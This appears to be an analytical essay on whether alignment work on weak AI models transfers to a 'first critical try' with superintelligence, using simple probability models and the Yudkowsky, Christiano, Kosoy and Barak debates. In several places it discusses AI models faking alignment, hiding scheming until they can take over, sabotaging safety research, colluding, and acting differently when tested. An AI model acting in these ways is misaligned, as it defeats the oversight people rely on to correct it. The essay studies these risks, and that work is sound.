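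His standard for success was low, since he would have accepted a system that could carry out one decisive task and had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought most of the danger comes from having to succeed the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone. He did not think a group could avoid this by building only weak systems, because he expected about five other groups to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first group.

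### What each premise attacks

Developers cannot train a model by letting it take lethal actions, checking whether it killed its operators and correcting it. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where they could be lethal. Their method must therefore still work under a large distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. This part of the argument is an objection to technique transfer.

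Yudkowsky also argued that some problems will first appear in dangerous systems. A weak model never has a real opportunity to overthrow its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Lacking better information, he guessed that an AI deliberately appearing more aligned than it is would be about the median problem of superintelligence in order of appearance. Some current models secretly break rules, and do so less when they notice a test. This is arguably an early form of that problem, so by his guess about half the problems are still to come. A weak model's clean record would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for those later problems, so this part of his argument is an objection to evidence transfer.

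*AGI Ruin* discusses skill only briefly. It says that programmers and operators who are used to harmless systems will also be in unfamiliar conditions when they meet a dangerous one, and that their ways of working may fail. This is true, but newcomers would be in the same position, so the remark doesn't refute skill transfer.

If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can fix the fault and try again, so iterative alignment stops working when people need it most. But this doesn't make any of the three claims false. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand.

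*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes having to get something right the first time from being unable to learn enough from safer attempts. Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of often conflating them. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first try because engineers had learned what they needed in settings where mistakes did less harm. A single chance is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely. Even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely.

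### A small model of one chance

A simple calculation separates the effects. Let a be the probability that a technique works on a strong model immediately. If it fails, let b be the probability that people survive the failure and notice it, and c the probability that they then repair the technique in time. The chance of success is

a + (1 − a)bc

The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | a | b | c | Chance of success |
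|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are usually survivable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Failures are rarely survivable | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Rarely survivable, after better preparation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Usually survivable, after better preparation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

Losing the chance to repair a failure cuts the probability of success from 0.78 to 0.23, even though the technique is no worse. Earlier evidence and skill can still raise *a*, because developers use them before they run the strong model. In this example, they bring the probability of success back up to 0.52.

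The same preparation adds 29 percentage points when failures are rarely survivable, but only 8 when people can usually repair them. Someone who accepts that there is only one chance should therefore value preparation more, provided that it raises a. The model also leaves out the possibility that evidence could persuade developers not to run the system at all.

### Failures that nobody notices

b can be low even when a failure is harmless at first, because people may not notice it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explored this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth reasoned that humanity probably survives if this works for AI, so the worlds where AI kills people are mostly ones where it doesn't work. He thought researchers should concentrate on those worlds.

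Wentworth thought more ordinary failures were at least as likely to break the loop as a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive model. He imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it similarly rewards a model for faults that people overlook.

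People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and shares the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The generator passes every test. Leaded petrol also passed its tests, since engines ran more smoothly on it and the harm took decades to show. Asking experts what to look for helps only people who can tell good experts from bad ones.

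Evidence since 2022 supports part of this. RLHF has made some problems harder to see, but researchers still noticed the misleading answers and the sycophancy, so RLHF hasn't stopped iteration.

Wentworth's advice about where to concentrate also depends on how much risk remains in a world where iteration usually works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first row of the table describes our world and a 30% chance that the second does. About 40% of the total risk of failure then comes from the world where people can usually repair their mistakes, so fixing ordinary, visible faults would still prevent a good deal of harm.

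### How much can preparation achieve?

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), using historical examples such as NASA's Mars Observer probe. NASA prepared the probe using known physics, experience from earlier probes and tests on Earth, but lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. What NASA had already learned brought the mission close to success, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

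His example of the Viking 1 lander is about the risk of relying on repair. Engineers had designed the lander so that they could update its software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. A commenter objected that this mistake happened on Earth, where more careful checking could have caught it. Viking therefore supports careful preparation as much as it supports not relying on repair, and Mars Observer is the better example for a pessimist.

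Preparation can also do harm. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, based on the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion long enough for them to move troops there. German forces got through faster than expected in 1940, and France had no second attempt. Yudkowsky thought the commanders' confidence in what they had learned was part of the problem. In the small model, such experience would lower a.

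The pessimist can accept the formula and still reply that preparation raises a very little. To see how, split a into two factors. Let v be the chance that developers solve every problem they can see in weak models, and h the chance that no hidden problem then ruins the result:

a = v × h

Suppose preparation raises v from 0.25 to 0.625. If h is 0.8, a rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as in the table. If h is 0.1, a rises only from 0.025 to about 0.06, and it could not exceed 0.1 even if every visible problem were solved perfectly. When failures are rarely survivable, the total chance of success then rises only from about 6% to 10%.

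Researchers can try to expose hidden problems early by provoking them, as they do with model organisms. According to *AGI Ruin*, this would require them to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that carry over to the real ones. If each step had an 80% chance of success given success at the earlier ones, the chance of completing all three would be 51%. Yudkowsky was much less hopeful. He expected that training a weak model not to seize power in a toy setting would produce local patches that a superintelligence's very different thinking would break.

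Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with space engineering. NASA starts with a design that should work according to known science, then works to make it succeed in practice. If someone asked its engineers for a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing, their careful procedures would not help, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks researchers understand the inside of a language model even less well than biologists understand ageing.

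In a comment on the 2026 essay, Samuel Marks agreed that there will be critical tries but expected work on weaker AIs to change the odds substantially. That work includes alignment research, strengthening society's defences and getting useful research out of the AIs themselves. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. He thought Yudkowsky had shown how preparation can fail but had not answered the best reasons to expect it to work.

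The model can't settle this disagreement because h is one of its inputs. Nobody can estimate h by counting problems in weak models, since h concerns problems those models don't show. Researchers could do somewhat better by listing, before each new generation, the faults they expect. If few unlisted faults appeared over several generations, a higher value of h would become more credible. So far researchers have been surprised, including by every way Anthropic's automated researchers cheated in April. But even a long run of accurate lists would be weak evidence about a problem that can appear only when a model has a real opportunity to take over.

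### Aligning one slightly stronger model at a time

Optimists often answer that developers can get from today's models to superintelligence in small steps. Josh Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) makes this argument in reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Developers would first build AI researchers of roughly human ability that they can trust. Thousands of copies, working at perhaps ten times human speed, would build a slightly more capable successor, which would build the next. No system would have to align one far smarter than itself, and the labour available for oversight would grow as the systems became more capable.

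The first system need not be trustworthy in every situation. Clymer imagined agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers would ask them to build an agent that is reliable on 24-month tasks. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month task. They could also give the agent in training hard forecasting questions about past events, looking up the answers but hiding them from that agent. Clymer called this a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned systems produce better aligned ones.

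Garriga-Alonso also expects each aligned model to help align the next. In a comment on Hubinger's 2025 essay, he compared this process to mathematical induction, which proves that something holds for the first case and that each case implies the next. His first case was Claude 3 Opus, which he considered aligned. He added that a new model is less capable than its finished predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor can help set the new model's values early.

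He cited Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment as evidence for the later steps. Other commenters pointed out that the people and the assistant in that experiment had complementary skills. For example, on the long stories, the assistant had the whole text, but the people were better at reading comprehension. This advantage would shrink as AI became better than people at everything, so the experiment is weak evidence for the later steps.

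The chain requires every generation to have good enough evidence about its successor. No single technique has to work at every scale, since each generation can invent its own.

### Do the errors accumulate?

A commenter on Clymer's essay supposed that alignment survives each step with a probability of 98%. At that rate, it survives 10 steps with a probability of 82% and 34 steps with a probability of about 50%. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Mowshowitz compared an earlier plan of this kind to a game of telephone, in which each player passes on the previous player's mistakes and adds new ones.

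Both objections assume that later generations don't correct inherited errors, which is what Clymer hopes they will do. Suppose each model inherits a fraction r of its predecessor's misalignment and acquires an amount d of its own:

new misalignment = r × (old misalignment) + d

If misalignment starts at zero and d is 1, then with r at 0.5 it never exceeds 2, however long the chain. With r at 1, it reaches 10 after ten generations, and with r at 1.2, it reaches 26. Clymer's basin exists if r stays below 1 and misalignment settles at a safe level.

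There is little evidence about r. OpenAI's chains of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles but not on human preferences. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the stronger Opus 4.8 tested only one link, with measurable faults.

In his reply to Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger described how r could exceed 1. A misaligned model too weak to take over could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, so that a more capable descendant could take over. Hubinger agreed that the chain was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he worried that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Someone else replied that standard measures of general capability rise roughly in a straight line over time. Neither kind of curve measures the relevant quantity, which is how hard it is for one model to oversee the next.

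### The step that nobody can take back

Even if every increase in ability is small, one of them will be the first to give an AI a realistic chance of taking over. Yudkowsky compared this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The person is the same in both cases but can tell when stealing is worthwhile.

Clymer answered that an AI with the ability to take over may still be doing the kind of research task it was trained on. To seize power, it would have to disobey instructions in a familiar setting. Conditions change drastically only if people give it control of, say, an army and tell it to do as it thinks best. This is a good reply to the fear that alignment breaks by accident in new circumstances, but it doesn't help against a model that has been behaving well while it waits for an opportunity. Clymer accepted that early systems might do this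 and considered the question open.

The small model shows how much the irreversible step matters. Take a chain of ten steps in which the technique works immediately with a probability of 0.9 each time, and keep c at 0.8. Failures are survivable and noticed with a probability of 0.9 on ordinary steps and 0.05 on irreversible ones:

| Irreversible steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
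| Only the last | 70% |
| All ten | 36% |
| Only the last, where hidden problems cut a to 0.2 | 18% |

One irreversible step adds little risk if it is otherwise like the nine before it, but the whole chain fails if that step brings problems the earlier ones never revealed. The successor argument therefore shrinks the unfamiliar part of the problem but leaves the dispute over hidden problems unresolved.

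*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives another reason for doubt, which Clymer quotes. It argues that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that people could not trust such an AI before they had solved the problem. A human-level AI would tell them that it couldn't solve the problem either. Clymer replied that trustworthy agents for one-year research projects would be enough to start the process. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares such plans to building moon rockets out of wood and treating a switch from maple to oak as progress towards a material that can withstand rocket fuel. The analogy shows that steady improvement need not lead to a solution, but it assumes that current methods are as unsuited to alignment as wood is to moon rockets.

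There may be more than one irreversible step. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, pointed out in the discussion of the 2026 essay that two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, both succeed only 44% of the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay considered an endless series of tries. With independent risks of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, the chance of surviving them all falls towards zero, reaching 10% after 81 tries. With risks of 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on, it never falls below 90%. To keep the chance of survival from falling towards zero, the risks have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Kokotajlo and Marks both expect a limited number of tries, because AIs would eventually either cause a catastrophe or be able to handle the problem from then on.

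### Making the step smaller

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay from March 2026, accepts that experiments on weaker systems leave out something critical, but argues that theoretical plans have the same weakness. People who reason about superintelligence draw on what they have learned from a world that doesn't contain one, and they have no way to check the result. Newton's theory of gravity worked well until astronomers measured Mercury's orbit precisely. They tried to save the theory by proposing an unseen planet, but the solution was Einstein's new theory of space and time.

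NASA lost Mars Observer despite knowing the relevant laws of physics, which supports this argument. But some plans are still less uncertain than others. A theory that explains why a method works may stay reliable further from the original conditions than a pattern in test scores would, and the essay itself calls for theories that have correctly predicted what new capabilities do.

The essay also argues, against Wentworth, that people can make iteration more likely to work. He wrote as if they find themselves either in a world where it works or in one where it doesn't. Developers could make each model only slightly more powerful than the last, and wait to train the next until they can show that the current one is aligned and understand why. That would raise a by reducing the unfamiliar part of each step. Measuring a model's effects continuously would raise b by helping people notice failures,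 as would stronger defences, including monitoring by weaker but trusted AIs, by helping people survive them. Waiting longer between models would raise c by leaving more time for repair.

These changes can matter a great deal even if the technique itself doesn't improve. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.8, raising b from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the chance of success from 0.52 to 0.70.

Kokotajlo described the same task as making the first critical try less of a first or less critical. Realistic tests that a model doesn't recognise as tests would make it less of a first, while monitoring, backup systems and rewards for cooperative AIs could make it less critical. Carlsmith recommended keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. But if people need other AIs to restrain the most powerful one, they might all take over together. Developers would then have to make it hard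 for the AIs to coordinate, or rely more on defences that aren't agents.

The March essay concedes that big mistakes could still be fatal and that most of the measures it proposes would require much less competition between developers. Kokotajlo considers competition one of the largest obstacles. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, the AIs told their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time, but the chief executive overruled them for fear that a rival would get ahead.

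## How do debaters talk past each other?

Researchers have argued in public about the single chance since *AGI Ruin* appeared, and they often answer a claim that the other side did not make. This happened in three exchanges between people who knew the subject well and agreed about more than their tone suggests. Separating technique, evidence and skill makes their remaining disagreements easier to see.

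### Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with a long list of agreements. His first disagreement was that Yudkowsky often equivocates between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted that there is a first critical try but said that people can learn from what comes before it.

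The claim that nobody can learn from earlier experiments amounts to denying evidence transfer, and Christiano answered it with examples. Researchers can study toy models of alignment failures, work toward interpretability standards they cannot yet meet, and try to resolve unanswered theoretical questions. He expected a lot of useful feedback from such work.

In *AGI Ruin*, though, Yudkowsky had accepted that people can learn from weaker systems. His pessimism requires only that they learn too little. Christiano's examples show that people learn something from these systems, but don't settle whether they will learn enough.

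In his reply, Christiano wrote that no current plan had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification, so he was not defending current methods, though readers could easily think he was. A method that developers have to redesign after it fails has not transferred, so he and Yudkowsky were close on technique transfer. They disagreed about how large a distribution shift a method must survive. Christiano expected developers to keep training as intelligence gradually increases, so that no method has to get from low to high intelligence in one step.

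Yudkowsky expected people to see few problems in advance, partly because an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is may conceal its other faults. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception early. He added that the concealment hardly changes the overall chance of success, because people who fail to solve deception will die anyway, and those who solve it can then study the other problems.

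This reply assumes that developers are as likely to solve problems they discover late as problems they can see from the start. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have a 60% chance of solving deception and then a 70% chance of solving everything it was hiding. Their overall chance of success is 42%. It would be the same if every problem had been visible from the start, because they would still have to solve all of them. But problems discovered late leave less time for repair. If that cuts the 70% to 40%, the overall chance falls to 24%. Developers also have to know that they have solved deception, which is difficult when a model can recognise tests.

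Christiano's other main complaint was that Yudkowsky was too quick to become pessimistic about research on a technique when the technique didn't immediately solve a problem. An objection to one way of using interpretability tools in training, for instance, does not show that every way will fail. Future researchers get to choose the details, so a critic has to ask whether the objection will still be hard to overcome once they know more. Christiano put this in terms of the existential quantifier, the part of a logical statement that means "there is at least one". A pessimist has to rule out every version of a method, because the optimist needs only one to work.

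How much it helps to try many versions depends on why versions fail. If researchers can try 20 versions and each has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If all 20 depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that either all work or all fail, the chance is only 10%. Researchers also have to recognise the working version before they rely on it, so it again matters whether tests on weak models are informative. And they have to find it in time. Yudkowsky had already allowed, in his comments on Cotra's draft, that a simple method might exist, but he doubted that anyone would find it soon enough.

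The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is partly about skill, though neither used the word. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky inferred the difficulty of alignment largely from his own attempts to solve it, and that society had spent very little effort on the problem. He wrote that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He therefore saw MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility (accepting correction from people) as weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

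Once the claims are separated, they still disagree about how many dangerous problems will appear early and how quickly researchers can turn knowledge of those problems into a working method, which are both factual questions. They agree that success in business won't force anyone to solve alignment, because companies can probably build valuable products without doing so. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

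### Kosoy's two camps and Yudkowsky's correction

In December 2023 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, reviewed Christiano's reply and divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers are named after prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with roughly today's methods. They tend to be more optimistic and to expect gradual progress, and they prefer to reproduce problems in the laboratory and iterate. Poets tend to be more pessimistic, expect more sudden progress, and prefer to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counted Christiano as a Proser, and herself and Yudkowsky as Poets. She also said that almost nobody considers either kind of research completely worthless.

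The names are convenient, but each covers a mood, a forecast and a preferred way of working, and these don't always go together. For example, a person can expect every current method to fail and still think experiments are the best way to find out why.

Yudkowsky objected to being called a Poet. He did not believe that people could solve the problem on paper, or by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that the behaviour generalises to dangerous levels. He thought that guessing the solution is "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems to learn from. He urged humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building such systems and make themselves more intelligent before they try again. Kosoy then changed her description of him to a "sort-of Poet" who differs from the type in an important way.

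His remark about hoping that behaviour generalises denies technique transfer. The rest of his comment is compatible with evidence transfer. He called the task impossibly hard *even with* the weaker attempts, which makes sense only if those attempts help somewhat. But he thinks that experiments and theory together are not enough for people of present ability.

Evidence can transfer and still be too weak to justify carrying out a plan. If research on weak models raised the probability that a plan will work from 1% to 5%, the evidence would be quite strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 5, but carrying out the plan would still be reckless. Someone who answers Yudkowsky by listing what researchers have learned is therefore answering a claim he did not make. An effective answer must show that the probability is already high, or that further work can make it high.

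Someone asked Yudkowsky how augmented people would solve the problem, if not with weaker attempts or clever theory. He replied that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. So they might run the same experiments as today's researchers but judge the results better. On this view, people lack good judgement, and that is where skill transfer would matter most. Yudkowsky evidently doubts that practice on weak models will improve judgement enough, but he gave no argument for this in the exchange.

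He also declined to share his guesses about a solution because, he said, any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further. A commenter replied that starting a field may take different skills from building on it. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics, yet did useful work once others had. This is a fair objection to judging a field by whether its members could have started it, but it does not show that anyone has yet laid the foundations of alignment.

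Yudkowsky's alternative, augmenting human intelligence, also depends on people's values carrying over. One commenter thought it was a worse version of OpenAI's plan to build AI that does alignment research. Another answered that the two differ, because augmentation makes minds that are presumed to be aligned more intelligent, whereas AI developers have to align minds that are presumed to be intelligent. The first commenter, quoting someone else, replied that anyone who distrusts complex systems that nobody can analyse piece by piece should also distrust people with an IQ above 300 and ordinary human drives for status. A further reply was that humans already care about others to some extent and would probably continue to after moderate changes to the brain. A language model may produce good outputs through mechanisms that have nothing to do with caring.

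This last disagreement is substantive. Both sides accept that a weaker mind's good behaviour can sometimes predict a stronger one's, but they disagree about whether the causes of good behaviour in language models will persist as the models become stronger. Steel's method of comparing causes, which biologists used on aflatoxins, is more relevant to that question than any count of well-behaved models.

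Kosoy's position shows how little one can infer about a person's views from their camp. She agreed that Prosers would learn some of what they hoped to, but worried that they would not learn enough in time unless development stopped. She thought experiments, including those on weak models, were especially valuable when a solid theory helps researchers interpret and extrapolate the results, and that such a theory was sorely missing. She was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because she believed her own theoretical research could solve problems that MIRI had not. The two "Poets" therefore disagreed about whether people can solve alignment on paper, a belief that Poets were supposed to share.

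Kosoy also challenged one of Christiano's reasons for trusting observations, which was that AIs are unlikely to hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity because training constantly selects for systems that do impressive things. She replied that this depends on how developers train the system. If they train it in an area with plenty of data and then use it in one with little, it could fail on purpose there. So poor performance is better evidence of inability in areas where training has rewarded success.

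### Barak, Yudkowsky and gradual progress

Barak works on alignment at OpenAI and co-authored its research with Apollo on covert action. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he gave his impressions of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His main objection was that their view is too "binary" and implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between current AI and superintelligence. He argued that capabilities have grown continuously so far and that different skills will pass human level at different times. He therefore expects people to see many accidents before any system can kill everyone, and to have more than one chance to get alignment right.

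He also called the binary view "anti empirical". It seemed to him that no success in alignment would change the authors' minds, because they would count every result as coming before the threshold and expect it not to generalise. This objection is about whether evidence transfers, while the remark about a threshold is about the pace of progress.

Yudkowsky responded that he meant the gap between conditions where people survive their failures and can learn from them, and conditions where a failure kills them. He argued that people still have to generalise across this gap even if AI moves smoothly from one to the other. He complained that some audiences keep hearing this as a claim about sudden leaps in ability or about a single dominant AI.

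Gradual progress in AI does not guarantee gradual warnings. To illustrate this, a commenter supposed that an AI's estimate of its chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and that it acts when the estimate reaches some threshold, say 23%. Its ability grows smoothly, but observers see nothing wrong for 22 days.

But the need to generalise does not show that people will generalise badly. In his comment, Yudkowsky also does not answer Barak's complaint about evidence, since he does not mention any result that would make him more optimistic.

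Barak's next reply also missed the point. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to assume that people can learn nothing useful from failures that fall short of killing everyone. Another participant called this a straw man. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a rocket, where engineers learn a great deal from simulations and tests but can adjust much less after lift-off. Barak was defending the transfer of evidence, but Yudkowsky had said only that a method must eventually work in untested conditions. A different commenter noted that Barak appeared to accept the need to generalise and to be arguing that people can do it.

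### Asking for the full argument

One person in the discussion had often seen Yudkowsky make this argument in passing and asked where he had set it out in depth. The questioner agreed that conditions where mistakes kill people are different from safer ones, but thought the two might be similar in the respects that matter, just as America and Australia are similar enough that a machine built in one usually works in the other. The questioner thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that this particular change of conditions is risky.

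Someone cited *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that the important difference between an AI that people can safely test and a superintelligence is opportunity, because only the superintelligence correctly sees itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone. It gives the example of people considering a co-worker named Bob as dictator of their country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job.

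Researchers might try to fake the opportunity, but this tests only an AI dumb enough to be fooled. They might also develop a theory of how the AI thinks and use it to predict what the AI would do with real power. The book's online material accepts this in principle but warns that the theory itself would be untested in that situation. In effect, it accepts that evidence from weak models can transfer to strong ones if a good enough theory connects them. The book denies that anyone has such a theory.

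They make the same point with Newton's physics. In their example, aliens promise humanity great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's laws would have an enormous record of correct predictions and would still fail near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

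This is a good argument against relying on a long record of success. It is also a case of evidence transfer, since astronomers could safely observe Mercury's orbit, which indicated that the theory was incomplete. The technique fails in this story, but the observation that might have warned people is sound. It is difficult to give one small anomaly enough weight against thousands of successes.

The comparison with Bob is a better answer than the questioner's machine allows for, because it identifies a relevant difference between the test and the real situation, but it does not show how likely that difference is to matter. Power corrupts some people, but a Bob with no wish to rule would behave well in both jobs. The participant who supplied the passage admitted having little to offer beyond the idea that an AI able to take over has an incentive that a weaker one mostly lacks, and suspected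 that the two sides simply had different intuitions.

### Would a misaligned model give itself away?

Barak changed the comparison so that developers deploy many generations of Bob, each with more responsibility, first as an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a real mayor and later the governor of a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else. He considered this possible but highly unlikely, and expected misaligned tendencies to show up as increasingly large failures.

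Another participant described a scenario in which scheming AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, which may differ in important ways from the ones that escape detection. If X comes at the fifth generation and Y at the tenth, five generations will appear aligned whether or not they are. If models instead try to seize power before they can hide reliably, developers will see failed attempts and can learn from them. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he thought researchers could still get useful insights, including that the problems are getting worse.

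Whether X or Y comes first is a fact about AI systems, so definitions can't settle it. The order matters more to this exchange than whether progress is continuous, because ability could rise smoothly in either case.

One of Barak's collaborators on the same research also disagreed with him. This collaborator expected models to become more aware of their situation and companies to train against whatever misbehaviour they could observe. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then fall towards zero, which would look like progress even if alignment was failing.

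Events in 2026 gave both forecasts some support. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so serious failures became visible before any catastrophe, as Barak expected. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 had attack rates close to zero but more often suspected that they were being tested, which fits his colleague's forecast. Both forecasts can be right, since developers may see some failures and miss others.

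Barak wrote elsewhere in the discussion that current alignment methods would not scale, that researchers need to develop new ones, and that he did not expect success by default. Humanity might have many attempts and fail at all of them. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the warnings will come in time and be informative enough to act on.

### The slide in each direction

A forecast about methods can sound like a rejection of evidence, as it did in the same discussion. A commenter argued that superintelligence might come from a breakthrough as well as from scaling up present methods. Barak replied that no evidence could change the view of someone who imagines a breakthrough that makes current alignment methods irrelevant. The commenter answered that there was already empirical evidence against RLHF and against monitoring a model's chain of thought, and used this research on weak models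 to predict that both techniques would fail in systems powerful enough to kill people.

A pessimist is wrong to conclude from "this method will break" that "nothing is being learned". The conclusion follows only if the method will break for reasons that research on weak models cannot reveal. That may be true of a model waiting for its first real opportunity to take over, but it is false of overoptimisation, which researchers have measured and partly explained in small models.

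Optimists make the opposite mistake when they conclude from "we are learning a lot" that "the method will hold", because what people learn may count against the method. The team with the sycophantic model might start 50% confident in its recipe, then discover that the recipe works only where raters can recognise the mistakes. If its confidence drops to 10%, it has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 against the recipe.

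Good results can also be too narrow to support the conclusions people draw from them. Garriga-Alonso inferred from the good behavior of successive models that existing tools would probably suffice. That inference holds only to the extent that those models faced conditions that would have exposed a failure. Barak hoped that each generation would be more aligned than the last if researchers did their job right. Another participant replied that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models may appear more aligned while the undetected kinds get worse.

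Debaters often make assumptions about skill without noticing, when they express confidence or doubt about what future researchers will manage. Christiano's point about choosing details depends on people being able to choose well, while Yudkowsky's case for augmentation depends on the view that people of present ability can't. Neither cited a comparison between experienced researchers and equally able newcomers, which they would need to support a claim about skill.

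### Questions to ask of a sentence

A few questions usually reveal what somebody is claiming:

| Question about the sentence | Subject if the answer is yes | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a prediction about a strong model after developers apply a particular method? | Technique transfer | Which method, and may they redesign it? |
| Is it about whether a result on a weak model should change somebody's beliefs? | Evidence transfer | Beliefs about what, and by how much? |
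| Is it about people doing better because of earlier work? | Skill transfer | Better than whom, and at which task? |
| Is it about whether something is enough? | Adequacy | Enough for what, and by when? |
| Is it about whether people can recover from a failure? | The number of chances | Would they survive it, notice it and have time to repair it? |

A single statement may belong in more than one row. In another forum discussion, a commenter expected most or all current techniques to fail exactly when people need them to work, but added that even failed techniques could offer insight into what would work instead or how hard the problem is. The prediction of failure belongs in the first row and the remark about insight in the second. Somebody replied that the profit motive alone would solve alignment for language models, and that it would keep working at very high levels of capability. This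 reply addresses the prediction but not the remark about insight.

"Alignment work on current models won't transfer" does not fit any row until the speaker says which part of the work they mean. "We only get one shot" belongs in the last row, and someone who accepts it can still hold any view about the other four.

### Disagreements that clearer wording would not settle

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change the pessimists' expectations. One person wanted models to almost never fail at alignment tasks within their abilities, for example by not lying in their reasoning or deleting whole codebases. Another result they would accept was a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Either would make current plans more plausible to them but probably wouldn't change their overall view. Someone else warned against aiming for a failure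 rate of zero, because researchers would then count any reduction as progress, even if the models had only become better at hiding failures.

These answers are more useful than further argument about thresholds because they name results that researchers could obtain. They also show that Barak and his critics interpret a falling failure rate differently. Barak sees it as a sign of progress that people can check against what happens in the world. His critics think it could mean either better alignment or better concealment, so it may barely help to tell the two apart. Another commenter asked Barak a corresponding question for people who expect gradual progress, which is what least worrying event they would expect to lead to a pause in development.

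Time is the other real dispute, because evidence and skill are useful only if people can apply them before the critical try. Kosoy regarded the speed of AI progress as the source of many of the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano had used a model in which capability, x, improves at a rate proportional to its own square:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1 / (k(T − t))

Here t is time and k sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The curve is smooth but rises without limit as t approaches T. Kosoy suggested that there may be two such curves, one for AI that assists ordinary research and one for AI designed to improve itself, and that actual progress follows whichever is higher.

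As an example, let the curve for ordinary assistance have k = 1 and T = 10 years, and the curve for self-improvement k = 4 and T = 6 years. Self-improvement is weaker until the curves cross at about year 4.7. Capability then starts to grow four times as fast, though it does not jump, and the time left before it rises without limit drops from 5.3 years to 1.3. Developers who had planned their research around the slower curve would lose three quarters of the time they expected to have remaining.

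Barak doubted in 2025 that progress was heading that way, partly because large gains in efficiency would require new chips and data centres, which take time to build. He also pointed out that even rapid self-improvement takes time. If one model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the one before, the next two take four months and two months, and all the successors together take eight months. People would have those eight months to learn whatever they still needed to know.
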